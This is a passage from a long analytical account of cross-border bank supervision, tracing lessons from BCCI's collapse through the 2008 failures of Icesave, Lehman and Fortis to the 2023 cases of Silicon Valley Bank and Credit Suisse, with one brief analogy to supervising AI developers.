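The college also depended on the bank and its auditors for information, as Germany's regulator had with Herstatt. In the spring of 1989, Price Waterhouse told the college's members that some of BCCI's biggest borrowers were paying neither interest nor principal, and that the bank had paid out money before its credit committee approved it. Neither Luxembourg nor the Bank of England asked for any specific action, according to *The Regulators*, and Price Waterhouse approved the accounts again.

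Nelson gave the college more credit. He told the Commons that the scale of the fraud began to emerge only once regulators were meeting in a college and one firm was auditing the whole bank. The timing fits his account, but the audit was probably the main reason, since Price Waterhouse made all the discoveries of 1990 and 1991. Terence Higgins, from Nelson's own party, argued in the same debate that the college had been a mistake. He said the losses would have been far smaller if the Bank of England had refused this special arrangement and insisted on a single lead regulator.

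### From the auditors' warning to the closure

Early in 1990 Price Waterhouse told the Bank of England that BCCI's top managers had given it false information. In its report of 18 April, the accounting firm described some transactions as "false and deceitful" and said that nobody could yet tell how far the fraud went. The Bank could close BCCI or find someone to pay for its losses.

It chose a rescue in which the ruling family and government of Abu Dhabi, already large shareholders and depositors, agreed to put in money and guarantee the losses. *The Regulators* puts the sum at 1.2 billion dollars, but Corrigan and colleagues describe nearly 400 million dollars of new capital, which raised Abu Dhabi's stake from about 30 to 77 percent. The larger figure may include other support. With that promise, and with the agreement of the Bank and Luxembourg's regulator, Price Waterhouse approved the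 accounts for another year. BCCI's head office, senior staff and records moved to Abu Dhabi, out of reach of British courts. Two years later, investigators in Britain and the United States were still seeking access to them.

The rescue could work only if depositors did not learn why it was necessary. Robin Leigh-Pemberton, the Bank's governor, told Parliament that even a hint of official doubt would be "the kiss of death" for a bank. The senators found that the Bank also limited what it told other regulators for this reason. By their account, in the spring of 1990 it withheld information about the First American loans that the Federal Reserve had asked for, which delayed a full American investigation by about eight months.

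The Federal Reserve's timeline supports only part of this charge. Corrigan and colleagues testified that a supervisor in Luxembourg, not London, first mentioned the loans to them, in the autumn of 1989. When they asked for more, the supervisor reported difficulty getting the information, so it is uncertain whether the Bank of England refused a direct request. But the Bank had the auditors' findings in April and did not volunteer them to the authority that most needed them.

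The information finally came from a local prosecutor. Robert Morgenthau, the Manhattan district attorney, was investigating BCCI for fraud and had agreed in June 1990 to share evidence with the Federal Reserve. That autumn his office passed on a tip that a new Price Waterhouse report described large loans secured on First American's shares. The auditors at first refused to show the report to the Federal Reserve. On 10 December an American official read it in BCCI's London office and learned that the loans exceeded a billion dollars and that the borrowers were not repaying them. The Federal Reserve opened a formal investigation in early January, and in March it ordered BCCI to sell First American and leave the country.

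American agencies had also wasted time. In December 1988 a tax investigator told the Federal Reserve of an allegation that BCCI owned First American. The allegation came from a BCCI employee whom undercover agents had taped in a separate money-laundering case. The Federal Reserve asked First American's managers, who denied it. It did not obtain the tape for two years, although prosecutors had played it at a public trial. Corrigan and colleagues reply that the employee was only repeating a rumour, and that the law required them to have evidence before they acted.

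Meanwhile the Bank of England was discussing a plan to split BCCI into three banks, in London, Abu Dhabi and Hong Kong. This would have recreated the arrangement that had made BCCI impossible to supervise. In March 1991 the Bank commissioned a formal investigation from Price Waterhouse, and in late June the draft reported fraud on a significant scale, involving many people inside and outside the bank. Regulators in Britain, Luxembourg, the Cayman Islands and the United States acted together on 5 July. Authorities in 44 countries had closed BCCI's offices by the end of the month.

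*The Regulators* credits Morgenthau with forcing the closure, because an indictment was weeks away and would have caused a run on BCCI. British ministers credited the auditors' report. The dates fit both explanations, and the Bank had good reason to act on either.

The closure was much more orderly than Herstatt's. The Federal Reserve had advance notice, sent officials to a coordination unit in London and saw no serious disruption to American payments. But the BIS found that a few banks had paid BCCI their side of a currency deal and received nothing, and that the sums "were not minor". It advised supervisors to make sure they could close a bank outside business hours.

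### What the two inquiries blamed

The Senate and British inquiries agree on most events but judge the Bank of England differently. Kerry and Brown fault the Bank for the secrecy of April 1990, the removal of the records and the plan for three banks, and write that it had "inadvertently become partner to a cover-up". The Bank could have warned people who deposited money after that April, but it did not.

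Bingham found no cover-up, conspiracy or bad faith, according to the government's summary in Hansard (1992). He judged the closure appropriate and thought the Bank was right not to give BCCI's majority shareholders effective warning. He criticised the Bank's supervision in the years before the closure, when it had relied on Luxembourg for too long and had not followed up leads. Price Waterhouse and the Abu Dhabi shareholders had not told the Bank plainly enough what they knew, but it should have understood more from what they did say. In passages that members of parliament read out in the Commons, Bingham wrote that the Bank was entitled, and indeed obliged, to refuse a licence if it could not find out how a group did its business.

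Leigh-Pemberton argued that the evidence of April 1990 pointed to individual acts of fraud, not a fraudulent bank. He told Parliament that if the Bank closed every bank where it found an act or two of fraud, Britain would have rather fewer banks. Nelson added that the Bank's legal duty was to protect depositors, and that closing a bank always costs them money. He suggested that closing BCCI earlier might have hurt more people, because its assets had fallen from 23.5 billion dollars to 16 billion by the time it closed. This is a fair point about closing BCCI at its peak in the 1980s, but it does not answer Bingham's point about 1979, when the Bank could have refused a licence to a much smaller BCCI.

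Bingham had better evidence about the Bank's motives than the senators did. He heard from more than 200 witnesses, and the government says it gave him everything he asked for. The senators had only fragments of Price Waterhouse's reports, because the British firm refused their subpoena. But the finance minister and the Bank's own governor had chosen Bingham, and his terms of reference did not include judging the auditors or foreign regulators. The senators were freer to examine both, and they criticised the Federal Reserve as well as the Bank.

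The two verdicts conflict less than their language suggests, because honest officials can still do harm if their rescue of a bank depends on secrecy. Bingham asked whether officials had acted honestly, and the senators asked what the officials' silence had done to depositors.

The British government accepted all of Bingham's recommendations. It promised explicit powers to refuse or withdraw a licence when a group's structure or foreign secrecy laws obstruct supervision. It also promised to legally require auditors to report what they know to the Bank. The Bank set up a special investigations unit.

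### Who is paid when an international bank fails

Creditors in different countries had unequal claims on BCCI's remaining assets because national laws treat branches differently. Britain and Luxembourg follow the single-entity rule, which treats a bank and its branches as one company and lets creditors anywhere claim on all its assets. The United States follows the separate-entity rule for branches of foreign banks. The American authorities collect the branch's assets, along with anything else the foreign bank owns in the country, and pay the branch's creditors first. Any surplus goes to the liquidator in the home country.

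Suppose a failed bank owes 100 to creditors of its branch in a host country and 100 to creditors elsewhere. It has assets of 80 in the host country and 40 elsewhere, so it can pay 120 of the 200 it owes.

| Rule | Paid to host-country creditors | Paid to other creditors |
|---|---|---|
| Single entity | 60 | 60 |
| Separate entity | 80 | 40 |
| Separate entity, with host-country creditors also claiming their unpaid 20 elsewhere | about 87 | about 33 |

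In the third case, the 40 held elsewhere has to cover claims of 120, so creditors receive a third of each claim. English law's "hotchpot" rule stops a creditor from gaining by claiming in two places. Under that rule, the host-country creditors would keep their 80 but get nothing more until the other creditors had received the same proportion of their claims.

The total is 120 in every row, so ring-fencing by a host country changes who bears the loss but not its size. It can also change how regulators behave before a bank fails. If the host regulator in this example made the bank move another 20 into the country, local creditors would get all 100 and the others would get 20, so the home regulator would have strong reason to resist. BIS warns that a host that protects itself too strongly could cause the failure it fears. It also suggests that a home regulator may need to discount assets held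 in a separate-entity country when judging a bank's capital, because those assets may not be available to creditors elsewhere.

Countries also differ on whether a customer can subtract a debt to a failed bank from a deposit in it. Suppose a shopkeeper has 50 on deposit and owes 50 on a loan, and the liquidation pays creditors 60 percent of what they are owed. Under English law, the two amounts cancel out and the shopkeeper owes nothing. In Luxembourg, they generally stay separate once a court has ordered the liquidation, so the shopkeeper repays 50, gets back 30 and loses 20. The American rule lets the customer subtract the debt only if both amounts are in the same currency and on the same branch's books. BIS could not say which country's rule would prevail if a customer's loan and deposit were in different countries.

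American criminal law mattered more in BCCI's case than the American liquidation rule. The Federal Reserve had made BCCI shrink its American offices, which by July 1991 owed outsiders only about $17 million. But under a plea agreement that a federal court accepted in January 1992, the liquidators pleaded guilty on BCCI's behalf and gave up nearly everything it owned in the United States, about $500 million. Part of this went towards a fine and the possible losses of the American deposit insurance fund, and the rest towards innocent creditors worldwide. Bank supervisors have no say in such prosecutions, so they could not have predicted this result from the liquidation rules.

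Elsewhere the liquidators tried to treat all creditors alike. They planned to pool the assets of the Luxembourg and Cayman banks and add a contribution from Abu Dhabi. In return for the contribution, creditors would give up legal claims against Abu Dhabi. The liquidators expected to pay 30 to 40 cents in the dollar under this plan and less than 10 without outside money. Courts in Britain and the Cayman Islands approved it in June 1992. Luxembourg's court approved it in October after a creditor vote, but some creditors appealed. By November 1992 the liquidators had not yet paid creditors in any country, although Britain's deposit protection scheme had paid out 54 million pounds.

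### The minimum standards of 1992

The Basel Committee responded by turning parts of the Concordat into rules that its members expected one another to follow. Its *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) contains four such rules.

1. A home regulator that can do the job must supervise every international bank as a whole. It must receive figures for the entire group and check that they are reliable. It must also be able to forbid company structures that obstruct supervision, and to stop the bank from opening offices in particular countries.
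2. A bank needs the consent of both its home and host regulators before it opens an office abroad. If either regulator thinks that the Concordat's usual division of duties does not suit the bank, it must raise the matter and reach an explicit agreement with the other. A regulator that does nothing has accepted the usual division.
3. Home regulators must have the right to collect information from their banks' foreign offices. The two regulators should agree on this before they consent to a new office.
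4. If a bank does not meet these standards and its home regulator is not working to fix the problem, the host should keep it out. The host may instead admit it with restrictions, but must then supervise the local offices fully itself.

BCCI would have failed the first standard in every country, because Luxembourg had no figures for the whole group and could not have checked them. The second standard addresses regulators' habit of assuming that another authority is in charge. But it provides no remedy if the consultation fails, as it did in 1985 when Luxembourg asked Britain to take the lead and Britain declined. The only remedy then is the fourth standard, which is easiest to use against a bank that is still applying to enter a country. BCCI already had tens of thousands of British accounts when its regulators began to worry seriously.

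Contemporary reviewers doubted that the standards would be enough. *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), a law journal article by Duncan Alford, argues that the standards did not significantly improve regulation and left gaps through which banks could still escape it. GAO was more favourable in *Strengthening the Framework for Supervising International Banks* (1994), but found the standards fairly general. They also depended on capable officials, and regulators had little information on whether their foreign counterparts followed them. GAO suggested peer reviews and a central store of information on national practices. The British government had also proposed peer reviews, after Bingham called for independent monitoring.

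The United States had already gone further. Under the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act of 1991, a foreign bank can open a branch only if the Federal Reserve finds that the bank's home regulator supervises the whole group. The bank must also agree to give American regulators the information they want. The Federal Reserve can inspect any of a foreign bank's offices in the country and end the bank's US business if it breaks the law or takes unsafe risks. GAO points out that the Basel standards are less strict, because they let a host admit a bank whose home regulator does not supervise the whole group.

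The act would probably have kept BCCI from opening its American offices. It would have been less useful against the secret purchase of First American, where the named buyers were individuals rather than a foreign bank. Kerry and Brown also worried that the act did not exclude banks from countries whose regulators were very lax.

### Secrecy, shell branches and the Core Principles

The standards were difficult to put into practice, the third most of all. In late 1994 the committee set up a working group with regulators from offshore centres such as the Cayman Islands and Guernsey. The group's report, *The Supervision of Cross-Border Banking* (Basel Committee, 1996), makes 29 recommendations, and supervisors from 140 countries endorsed its principles in Stockholm.

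The main obstacle was bank secrecy. The working group dealt with this by separating what a home regulator needs routinely from what it needs only rarely. The regulator should always be able to learn about a foreign office's loans and other assets, where most of the risk is. It does not normally need depositors' names, but it should be able to get them in defined cases, for example if it suspects a serious crime. The host can attach conditions, such as allowing only supervisory staff to see the names. Home regulators should also be able to inspect foreign offices themselves, though host officials may accompany them or stop a visit that has a purpose other than supervision.

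Hosts had reason to be wary, because courts and parliaments can sometimes force a regulator to hand over what a foreign colleague has told it in confidence. Corrigan and colleagues had told Congress in 1991 that its power to demand documents made foreign regulators less willing to share them. The working group could not agree on what a visiting inspector should do on finding evidence of a crime. Most members thought the inspector should report it to prosecutors at home and inform the host, but some insisted that the host must approve first. The BCCI case supports the majority view, since prosecutors and regulators made progress there only after they began to exchange evidence.

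The report also closes gaps that regulators knew from BCCI. A "shell branch" is an office that is run from elsewhere and exists mainly on paper in the country that licenses it. That country must make sure that someone supervises it. "Parallel-owned banks" have the same owners but no common parent company, so there is no formal group to supervise. The report recommends that regulators bring them under consolidated supervision, if necessary by making the owners change the structure. An annex lists the elements of effective consolidated supervision, which host regulators could use to assess a home regulator. The Basel Committee still lists the report as current guidance.

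In September 1997 the committee published its Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision. The 25 principles cover a supervisor's work from licensing banks to closing failing ones. Regulators from several countries outside the Group of Ten, including China, Mexico and Russia, helped draft them. Three principles concern banks that operate across borders. Home regulators must supervise their banks' worldwide business as a whole and exchange information with the other regulators involved. Host regulators must hold foreign banks to the same standards as local ones and be able to share information with the home regulator.

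Little of this was new, but the Core Principles made it part of a general description of a sound supervisory agency, one with clear duties, independence and enough resources. Luxembourg had accepted consolidated supervision well before BCCI failed, but it lacked the staff, legal powers and access to carry it out. Like the Concordat, the Core Principles were soft law.

### Rules for designing a supervisory system

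One authority must be responsible for the whole firm, and regulators should agree on which one before the firm starts business. The choice should depend on where managers run the firm. Bingham wanted European law to require a bank's head office and its legal home to be in the same country, so regulators would not have to choose between two countries. An AI developer could also have its legal home in one country and its engineers and test records in another. The regulator with legal authority might then be unable to question anyone who understood the model.

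A structure that prevents supervision should be enough reason to refuse a licence. Heimann applied this rule in New York in the 1970s, while the Bank of England waited for proof of a fraud that the structure was hiding. The rule does the least harm when a firm first applies, because rejecting an established firm also harms its customers.

A college of regulators can help the responsible authority but cannot replace it. Someone has to chair it, set deadlines and check the firm's answers independently. Its members should include any regulator that could recognise what the evidence means, even if the firm does little business in that country. The United States had a weak claim to a seat in BCCI's college by the usual measures, because BCCI's open business there was minor.

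Regulators should also agree, before an emergency, on when they must warn one another, because a regulator arranging a rescue has a strong reason to keep quiet and can usually argue that disclosure would make matters worse. The agreement must protect confidential information and give regulators a lawful way to pass evidence of crime to prosecutors.

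## 2008 to 2023: Home and host supervisors in a crisis

After BCCI, regulators had rules on who should supervise an international bank, but still none on who should pay if it failed. In the autumn of 2008, Lehman Brothers, Fortis and Landsbanki, all large groups, collapsed or needed rescue within four weeks. Each time, governments and central banks looked after the part of the group in their own country first, even where their officials had worked together for years.

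### Icesave

Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank, began offering British savers an online account called Icesave in October 2006. Iceland belongs to the European Economic Area, which extends the European Union's single market to three neighbouring countries and lets a bank licensed in one member country open branches in all the others. The home regulator supervises a branch's solvency, as under the Concordat, but the host regulator has only limited powers over the branch's cash.

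Landsbanki already owned a British subsidiary, Heritable Bank, whose staff ran the Icesave accounts from day to day, but Landsbanki's directors put the deposits in its London branch. *Deposits in Financial Institutions in Branches Abroad* (2010), a chapter in the report of the Special Investigation Commission, an inquiry ordered by Iceland's parliament, found that they did so because British rules limited how much money a subsidiary could pass to the rest of the group. The choice made Iceland's deposit guarantee fund liable for up to about 20,900 euros per saver.

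Iceland could not afford this guarantee. Its law required the fund to hold only 1 percent of the deposits it covered, according to the EFTA Court's *Judgment Icesave Case*. By the middle of 2007 the London branch owed 5.5 billion pounds to its depositors, who included companies as well as savers. Iceland's central bank could create krónur, but the savers would want pounds, and the bank had only 1.2 billion pounds' worth of foreign currency.

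The host regulator, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), had little control over the branch and had given up much of it by exempting the branch from British cash rules until 2011 and leaving Iceland to supervise its cash. In early 2008 British newspapers began to ask whether Icelandic banks were safe, and savers withdrew 193 million pounds from Icesave in a few days around the end of March. One of Landsbanki's chief executives described its foreign deposits as "time-bombs", according to the central bank's draft minutes.

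Moving the accounts to the British subsidiary would have put them under British supervision and the British guarantee. A legal opinion estimated that this would take six months, and the FSA wanted a fifth of the bank's assets to move with the deposits. Landsbanki proposed the transfer on 4 April. Twenty days later, with the bad press fading and deposits growing again, it told the FSA that the transfer was now a medium- or longer-term plan. The FSA withdrew the exemption on 29 May. On the same day, Landsbanki started taking Icesave deposits through its branch in Amsterdam.

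In July the FSA demanded the transfer by the end of the year. By August Landsbanki feared that it could not move so many assets at once without its lenders' consent, and the FSA refused to relax its rules for a transfer in two stages.

Officials in both countries wanted the transfer, but nobody in Iceland took charge of it. Ministers and officials repeatedly told the Special Investigation Commission that pushing for it was some other authority's job. The central bank's governors assumed preparations were under way until 14 July, when Landsbanki told them otherwise. In March the central bank had lowered the reserves banks had to hold against deposits in foreign branches, although raising them would have discouraged banks from taking such deposits.

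On 3 October the FSA imposed requirements that in practice froze the branch's assets. The Icesave websites stopped working on 6 October, and Iceland's regulator took control of Landsbanki the next day. On 8 October the British government formally froze Landsbanki's assets under the Anti-Terrorism, Crime and Security Act of 2001. The order at first also covered Landsbanki-related money that Iceland's central bank and regulator held in Britain, and it stayed in force until June 2009. Meanwhile, Iceland moved domestic customers' deposits to a new bank and left the British and Dutch deposits in the old one.

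Each government was protecting its own public. The freeze kept assets in Britain that might help repay savers, but it also hit Iceland while its entire banking system was failing. A British parliamentary committee thought the freeze had made Britain an active participant in the turmoil rather than a passive observer. The Government of Iceland (2009) highlighted this view in nearly 1,400 letters to members of both houses of the British Parliament.

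British authorities repaid retail savers in full. That included 800 million pounds above the normal limit of 50,000 pounds per person, according to *The Turner Review*, the FSA's March 2009 study of the crisis. The Dutch authorities paid up to 100,000 euros per depositor. The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which enforces single-market rules in Iceland, later took Iceland to court for failing to ensure that these savers received the legal minimum of 20,000 euros.

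The EFTA Court dismissed the case on 28 January 2013. Its press release, *Application of the EFTA Surveillance Authority in the case of Icesave dismissed* (2013), explains that European law did not make the state responsible for payment when a crisis of this size overwhelmed the guarantee fund. The claim of unequal treatment failed partly because Iceland had moved the domestic deposits before its regulator made the declaration that activated the guarantee, so Icelandic savers never came under it. The Surveillance Authority had limited its case to the minimum payment, and the court did not decide whether Iceland had treated foreign savers unfairly in a wider sense.

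The British and Dutch governments eventually got their money back, because an Icelandic emergency law had put depositors ahead of the bank's other creditors. The Dutch central bank had recovered everything it paid out by August 2014, according to the Central Bank of Iceland's *Exemptions and foreign exchange transactions related to Icesave* (2015). Central Banking's *Dutch central bank sells claims on failed Icelandic lender Landsbanki* reports that it sold its last claims to Deutsche Bank. Britain had paid savers 4.5 billion pounds and received 4.6 billion by January 2016, according to HM Treasury's *UK authorities receive final payment from Icesave* (2016). The governments had therefore been fighting mainly over who would wait for the money and who would carry the risk that it never came. Nobody could have known in October 2008 that the money would be recovered, but an earlier agreement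 to share any final shortfall would have given the governments much less to fight about.

### Lehman Brothers

Lehman Brothers, an investment bank based in New York, consisted of 2,985 companies in about 50 countries. The US Securities and Exchange Commission monitored the holding company at the top, and European law accepted this as supervision of the whole group. The FSA therefore relied heavily on the Americans, although it supervised Lehman's main London company and knew its business well.

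That company was a subsidiary with its own capital and its own regulator, but the holding company managed nearly all the group's cash. On Sunday 14 September 2008 the London directors asked New York for assurances that it would make the next day's payments. At about 12:30 on Monday morning, New York told them it could not. A British court put the London company into administration, a form of insolvency, at 7:56 a.m. These times come from PwC's *Joint Administrators’ Proposals for Achieving the Purpose of Administration* (2008), the first report by the accountants who took over the company. The American parent announced its bankruptcy filing later that day.

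The administrators had less than 24 hours to examine the business before their appointment. They had to raise 100 million dollars to pay salaries and other essential costs. They also went to court to recover 8 billion dollars that had moved to New York, according to *PWC sues Lehman Bros over European funds removal*. They lacked full control of the computer systems, which London shared with the rest of the group. They controlled only the London facilities, and other Lehman companies claimed rights to some of the same intellectual property.

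Other authorities protected the parts of Lehman in their own countries. On the day of the bankruptcy, Japan's regulator stopped Lehman's Japanese unit from sending its remaining assets abroad. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent to Lehman's American brokerage firm, which stayed out of bankruptcy long enough for Barclays to buy part of it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Report and Recommendations of the Cross-border Bank Resolution Group* (2010) contrasts the brokerage firm with Lehman's London company, which had no such lender.

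### Fortis and the exception of Dexia

Fortis, a Belgian and Dutch bank and insurer, needed government money in 2008, and a lack of contact between regulators cannot explain why. Belgium's regulator led the supervision of the group and had long exchanged information with its Dutch counterpart. Fortis had bought part of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO in 2007 and struggled to finance the purchase. Large clients withdrew their deposits in the last week of September 2008. On 28 September the Belgian, Dutch and Luxembourg governments agreed to put in 11.2 billion euros, according to DW's *Shotgun Nationalization* (2008).

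Even this joint rescue followed national borders. Belgium promised 4.7 billion euros, the Netherlands 4 billion and Luxembourg 2.5 billion, each in return for 49 percent of the Fortis bank in its own country, according to Financial Mirror. Depositors kept withdrawing money, and the joint plan then broke up, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Ad Hoc Capital Injections*. The Dutch government never paid its 4 billion. Instead, it bought Fortis's Dutch businesses outright under measures announced on 3 October, according to the European Commission's decision on the rescue.

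On 6 October Belgium, in consultation with Luxembourg, announced further support for what remained of Fortis (*Press release from the Prime Minister and the Minister of Finance*, 2008). It raised its stake in the Belgian bank to 99 percent and agreed to sell 75 percent of the bank to the French bank BNP Paribas. In December a Brussels appeal court suspended this sale and ruled that Fortis's shareholders had to approve all the sales, including the completed one to the Dutch state. The shareholders rejected the first terms, and the sale to BNP Paribas went through only in May 2009.

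The Basel Committee found that the Belgian and Dutch regulators had judged the situation and its urgency differently. They had channels for sharing information but still did not agree on what to do.

Dexia, a bank with Belgian and French parents and a large business in Luxembourg, avoided a split in autumn 2008. On 9 October the three governments jointly guaranteed its borrowing. Belgium took 60.5 percent of the risk, France 36.5 percent and Luxembourg 3 percent, roughly in proportion to the shares held by each country's institutional investors and public authorities. Because the owners included many public bodies, the governments had a financial interest in the bank's survival and a ready formula for dividing the burden. Sharing the risk did not make the bank sound, however, and it needed a second rescue in 2011, when the governments broke up the group.

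### Why cooperation weakened

Regulators and finance ministries answer to their own taxpayers and depositors. In normal times, sharing information has little downside for them and helps everyone. But when a bank is failing, keeping money in one country often means losses in another. The Basel Committee concluded that national interests were most likely to drive decisions where countries had no agreed standard for sharing losses.

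An example shows why a careful host regulator may refuse to cooperate. A bank has subsidiaries in countries A, B and C, each with 10 in spare cash. Depositors begin to withdraw money from the subsidiary in A, and nobody knows how much they will take out.

| Withdrawals in country A | If the group can move cash | If each country ring-fences its cash |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | All three subsidiaries survive, with 5 left between them | A's subsidiary fails; B and C keep 10 each |
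| 40 | A's subsidiary fails, and B and C have no spare cash left | A's subsidiary fails; B and C keep 10 each |

If the regulator in country B counts only its own subsidiary's cash, it does best by ring-fencing in both cases. The whole group does better by moving cash in the first case and worse in the second. *The Turner Review* describes this conflict between a home regulator that wants cash to move freely and a host that wants to keep it. It adds that depositors may flee even a healthy subsidiary if they think the group is in trouble. Letting A's subsidiary fail could therefore cost country B more than the 10 it saved.

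Host regulators can rely little on a home regulator's promises in this situation. Kaupthing, another Icelandic bank, had a branch in Germany. On 8 October 2008, Iceland's regulator told its German counterpart that Kaupthing would give the branch enough cash to cover all deposits. The next day the Icelandic regulator took control of Kaupthing and announced a full guarantee of domestic deposits, and Germany froze the branch's payments. The Icelandic officials may well have believed their assurance, but they had no money to honour it.

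### Colleges, crisis groups and resolution plans

Governments first responded by organising cooperation better. They extended the supervisory college, which had not worked for BCCI, to 30 of the world's largest banks and insurers. By March 2009, 25 of these firms had one. The home regulator chairs each college, which meets in person at least once a year and holds many conference calls. Members compare what they know about the firm's risks and may agree on a common message to its managers. But a college has no legal powers, and its members keep their existing duties to their own countries.

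A college of supervisors was also the wrong group to handle a failure, because it did not include the officials who control public money. In April 2009 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from the Group of Twenty large economies and other financial centres, published principles for crisis cooperation. Under these principles, supervisors, central banks and finance ministries were to meet regularly to discuss what might prevent joint action if a particular firm got into trouble. In 2010 the Basel Committee also proposed that large banks plan for their own failure and that countries adopt similar legal tools. One such tool briefly stops a failing bank's trading partners from cancelling their contracts, so that officials have time to move the contracts to a sound bank.

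The FSB turned these ideas into an international standard in October 2011, the *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions*. "Resolution" means dealing with a failing bank outside ordinary bankruptcy so that its essential services continue. Under the standard, which is soft law like the Concordat, each country should give an authority the power to replace the bank's managers, transfer its business to a buyer or a temporary "bridge" bank, and impose losses on its shareholders and creditors. The main home and host authorities of each bank that matters to the global financial system form a crisis management group. They prepare a resolution plan, regularly test whether it would work, and sign an agreement on what information they will share.

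Many of these plans depend on a "bail-in", in which the bank's bondholders pay for its rescue. Suppose a group's parent company has 10 of shareholders' money and owes 30 to bondholders, and a foreign subsidiary loses 25. The home authority cancels the old shares, writes off 15 of the bonds and turns the other 15 into new shares. The bondholders now own a group with capital of 15, and the foreign subsidiary can stay open if the parent covers its losses.

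The host regulator has to trust that the parent bank will support its foreign subsidiary in a crisis. The FSB therefore agreed in 2015 that the largest banks should give each important foreign subsidiary, in advance, most of the loss-absorbing funds it would need. This makes cooperation more credible because it requires less trust, but it is also a mild form of ring-fencing.

### Ring-fencing

Some host regulators went further and made foreign banks keep more money locally at all times. They could require a branch to hold a minimum of local assets, require a subsidiary instead of a branch, or limit a subsidiary's lending to the rest of its group. The best-known example is a rule the US Federal Reserve adopted in February 2014. A foreign bank with at least 50 billion dollars of American assets outside its branches had to put its American subsidiaries under a single local holding company by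 July 2016. That company must meet American capital standards and pass American stress tests, which estimate its losses in a severe recession.

Kaupthing's British business is good evidence for this approach. Kaupthing had moved its British online accounts from a branch to a subsidiary after bad publicity about Iceland's deposit guarantee. On 8 October 2008, after the subsidiary ran short of cash, Britain closed it to new business and transferred the online accounts to the Dutch-owned ING Direct. British authorities still had to provide the money, but they did not need Iceland's permission to act.

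The same case also harmed the Isle of Man, where Kaupthing's British subsidiary had a subsidiary of its own. The Manx bank had placed about half of its assets with its parent in London. When its parent failed, more than 590 million pounds of the Manx bank's assets were stuck in Britain. The Manx government offered savers up to 150 million pounds, equal to 7.5 percent of the island's annual output.

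Even in good times, ring-fencing means a group needs more spare cash in total, because it cannot move that cash around. *The Turner Review* accepted this drawback and considered ring-fencing worthwhile. The Basel Committee's members could not agree on whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, but they agreed that ring-fencing was very likely in a crisis and recommended that banks and governments prepare for it.

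One country's ring-fence also encourages others to build their own. Michel Barnier, the EU's commissioner for financial services, warned the Federal Reserve in 2013 that its plan could provoke a protectionist reaction. In 2019 the EU adopted a local holding-company rule similar to the Fed's for large foreign groups with at least two banks or investment firms in the Union. European officials also wanted the rule for other reasons, including easier supervision, so it was not simply retaliation.

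### The euro area's pooled supervisor

*The Turner Review* argued that Europe's single market for banking needed either more power for host countries or more European integration. The euro area chose integration, and in November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) became the direct supervisor of the area's largest banks under the Single Supervisory Mechanism. In 1977, Blunden had thought such a step inconceivable.

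The ECB started by supervising about 120 banking groups, which held more than 80 percent of the area's bank assets. A bank normally qualifies for ECB supervision if it has more than 30 billion euros in assets or is one of the most important in its country. Each of these banks has a joint supervisory team of ECB staff and national officials, led by an ECB employee who usually comes from a different country than the bank. The team reviews the bank's risks, plans inspections and proposes decisions. The proposals go to a supervisory board on which every participating country has a seat, and then to the ECB's governing council, which can object.

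National regulators still supervise the smaller banks, which numbered several thousand at the start. They follow common ECB standards, and the ECB can take over supervision of a bank if it thinks this is necessary. This arrangement uses local knowledge for small, mostly domestic banks and shared officials for banks where one country's mistake could hurt others.

Euro area countries found it easier to share supervision than to share the costs of bank failures. They have a common authority for failing banks and a common fund that banks pay into, but deposit guarantees remain national. A host country whose own fund must repay local savers therefore still has reason to want cash kept in the local subsidiary.

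The failure of Sberbank Europe, the Austrian arm of Russia's Sberbank, tested this system in 2022. Depositors lost trust in the bank when Russia invaded Ukraine. Within days, European authorities had sold its Croatian and Slovenian subsidiaries to local banks and left the Austrian parent to insolvency proceedings in Austria. The process was orderly, but it still split the group up by country.

### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

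Two failures in March 2023 tested the other responses. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, lost $42 billion of deposits on 9 March, and American authorities closed it the next day. Esho and colleagues list faster bank runs among the implications of that spring's failures. Regulators abroad had almost no time to organise a joint response, however good their contacts in the United States.

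The Bank of England managed without one because Silicon Valley Bank's British business was a separate company. The bank had turned its London branch into a subsidiary in August 2022, as British policy expects of foreign banks that hold substantial deposits from small businesses. On Friday evening the Bank of England announced that it intended to put the subsidiary into insolvency. On Monday morning it instead sold the subsidiary to HSBC for one pound, and customers kept access to all their deposits, about 6.7 billion pounds. The American authorities' promise to protect all depositors did not cover those at the parent's Cayman Islands branch, who became ordinary creditors.

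The British subsidiary is the strongest case for ring-fencing in this record, but it was an easy one because the subsidiary was small and had its own capital, and a large bank wanted to buy it. These conditions might not hold for the local arm of a global investment bank.

Credit Suisse was a better test of the FSB's system, because its home and host authorities had spent a decade preparing for its failure. The Swiss regulator had a bail-in plan ready for the weekend of 18 and 19 March. The Swiss government instead arranged a takeover by UBS, the country's other global bank, for 3 billion francs in shares. It guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses, and the Swiss central bank offered large emergency loans. The regulator cancelled about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds, although the bank's shareholders received UBS shares.

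Karin Keller-Sutter, the Swiss finance minister, argued that following the plan would have been legal but would have done considerable economic damage. Her fear was reasonable, since banks were already failing in the United States that week and no country had tried a bail-in on a bank of this kind. In its October 2023 review, the FSB took a more favourable view of the plan and judged that the bail-in would have been feasible, though it noted unresolved legal problems with imposing losses on bondholders in other countries.

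American and British authorities knew a good deal in advance because they belonged to the core of Credit Suisse's crisis management group and had worked with the Swiss on the bail-in plan. Host countries outside that core were less well placed, and the FSB recommended extending communication and coordination to them. The treatment of the bonds also caused trouble outside Switzerland. On 20 March, the ECB's supervisors and two other EU authorities had to reassure investors that in the EU, shareholders would normally take losses before holders of such bonds. The Bank of England issued a similar statement.

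The preparation was useful because it gave the Swiss a fallback and gave the main host authorities a clear idea of what might happen. But the crisis group had prepared its members for only one outcome, and the Swiss government chose a different one, which relied on a Swiss buyer and Swiss public money. Foreign authorities could only adapt to it.

### Rules for sharing a crisis

Countries should agree on how to divide losses before any occur, and base each country's share on something they can measure. Dexia's guarantors based their shares on ownership, and a bank like Landsbanki's losses might have been divided according to the deposits it took in each country. The Basel Committee thought a broad international agreement on sharing losses was unlikely, but it encouraged arrangements for individual banking groups or regions.

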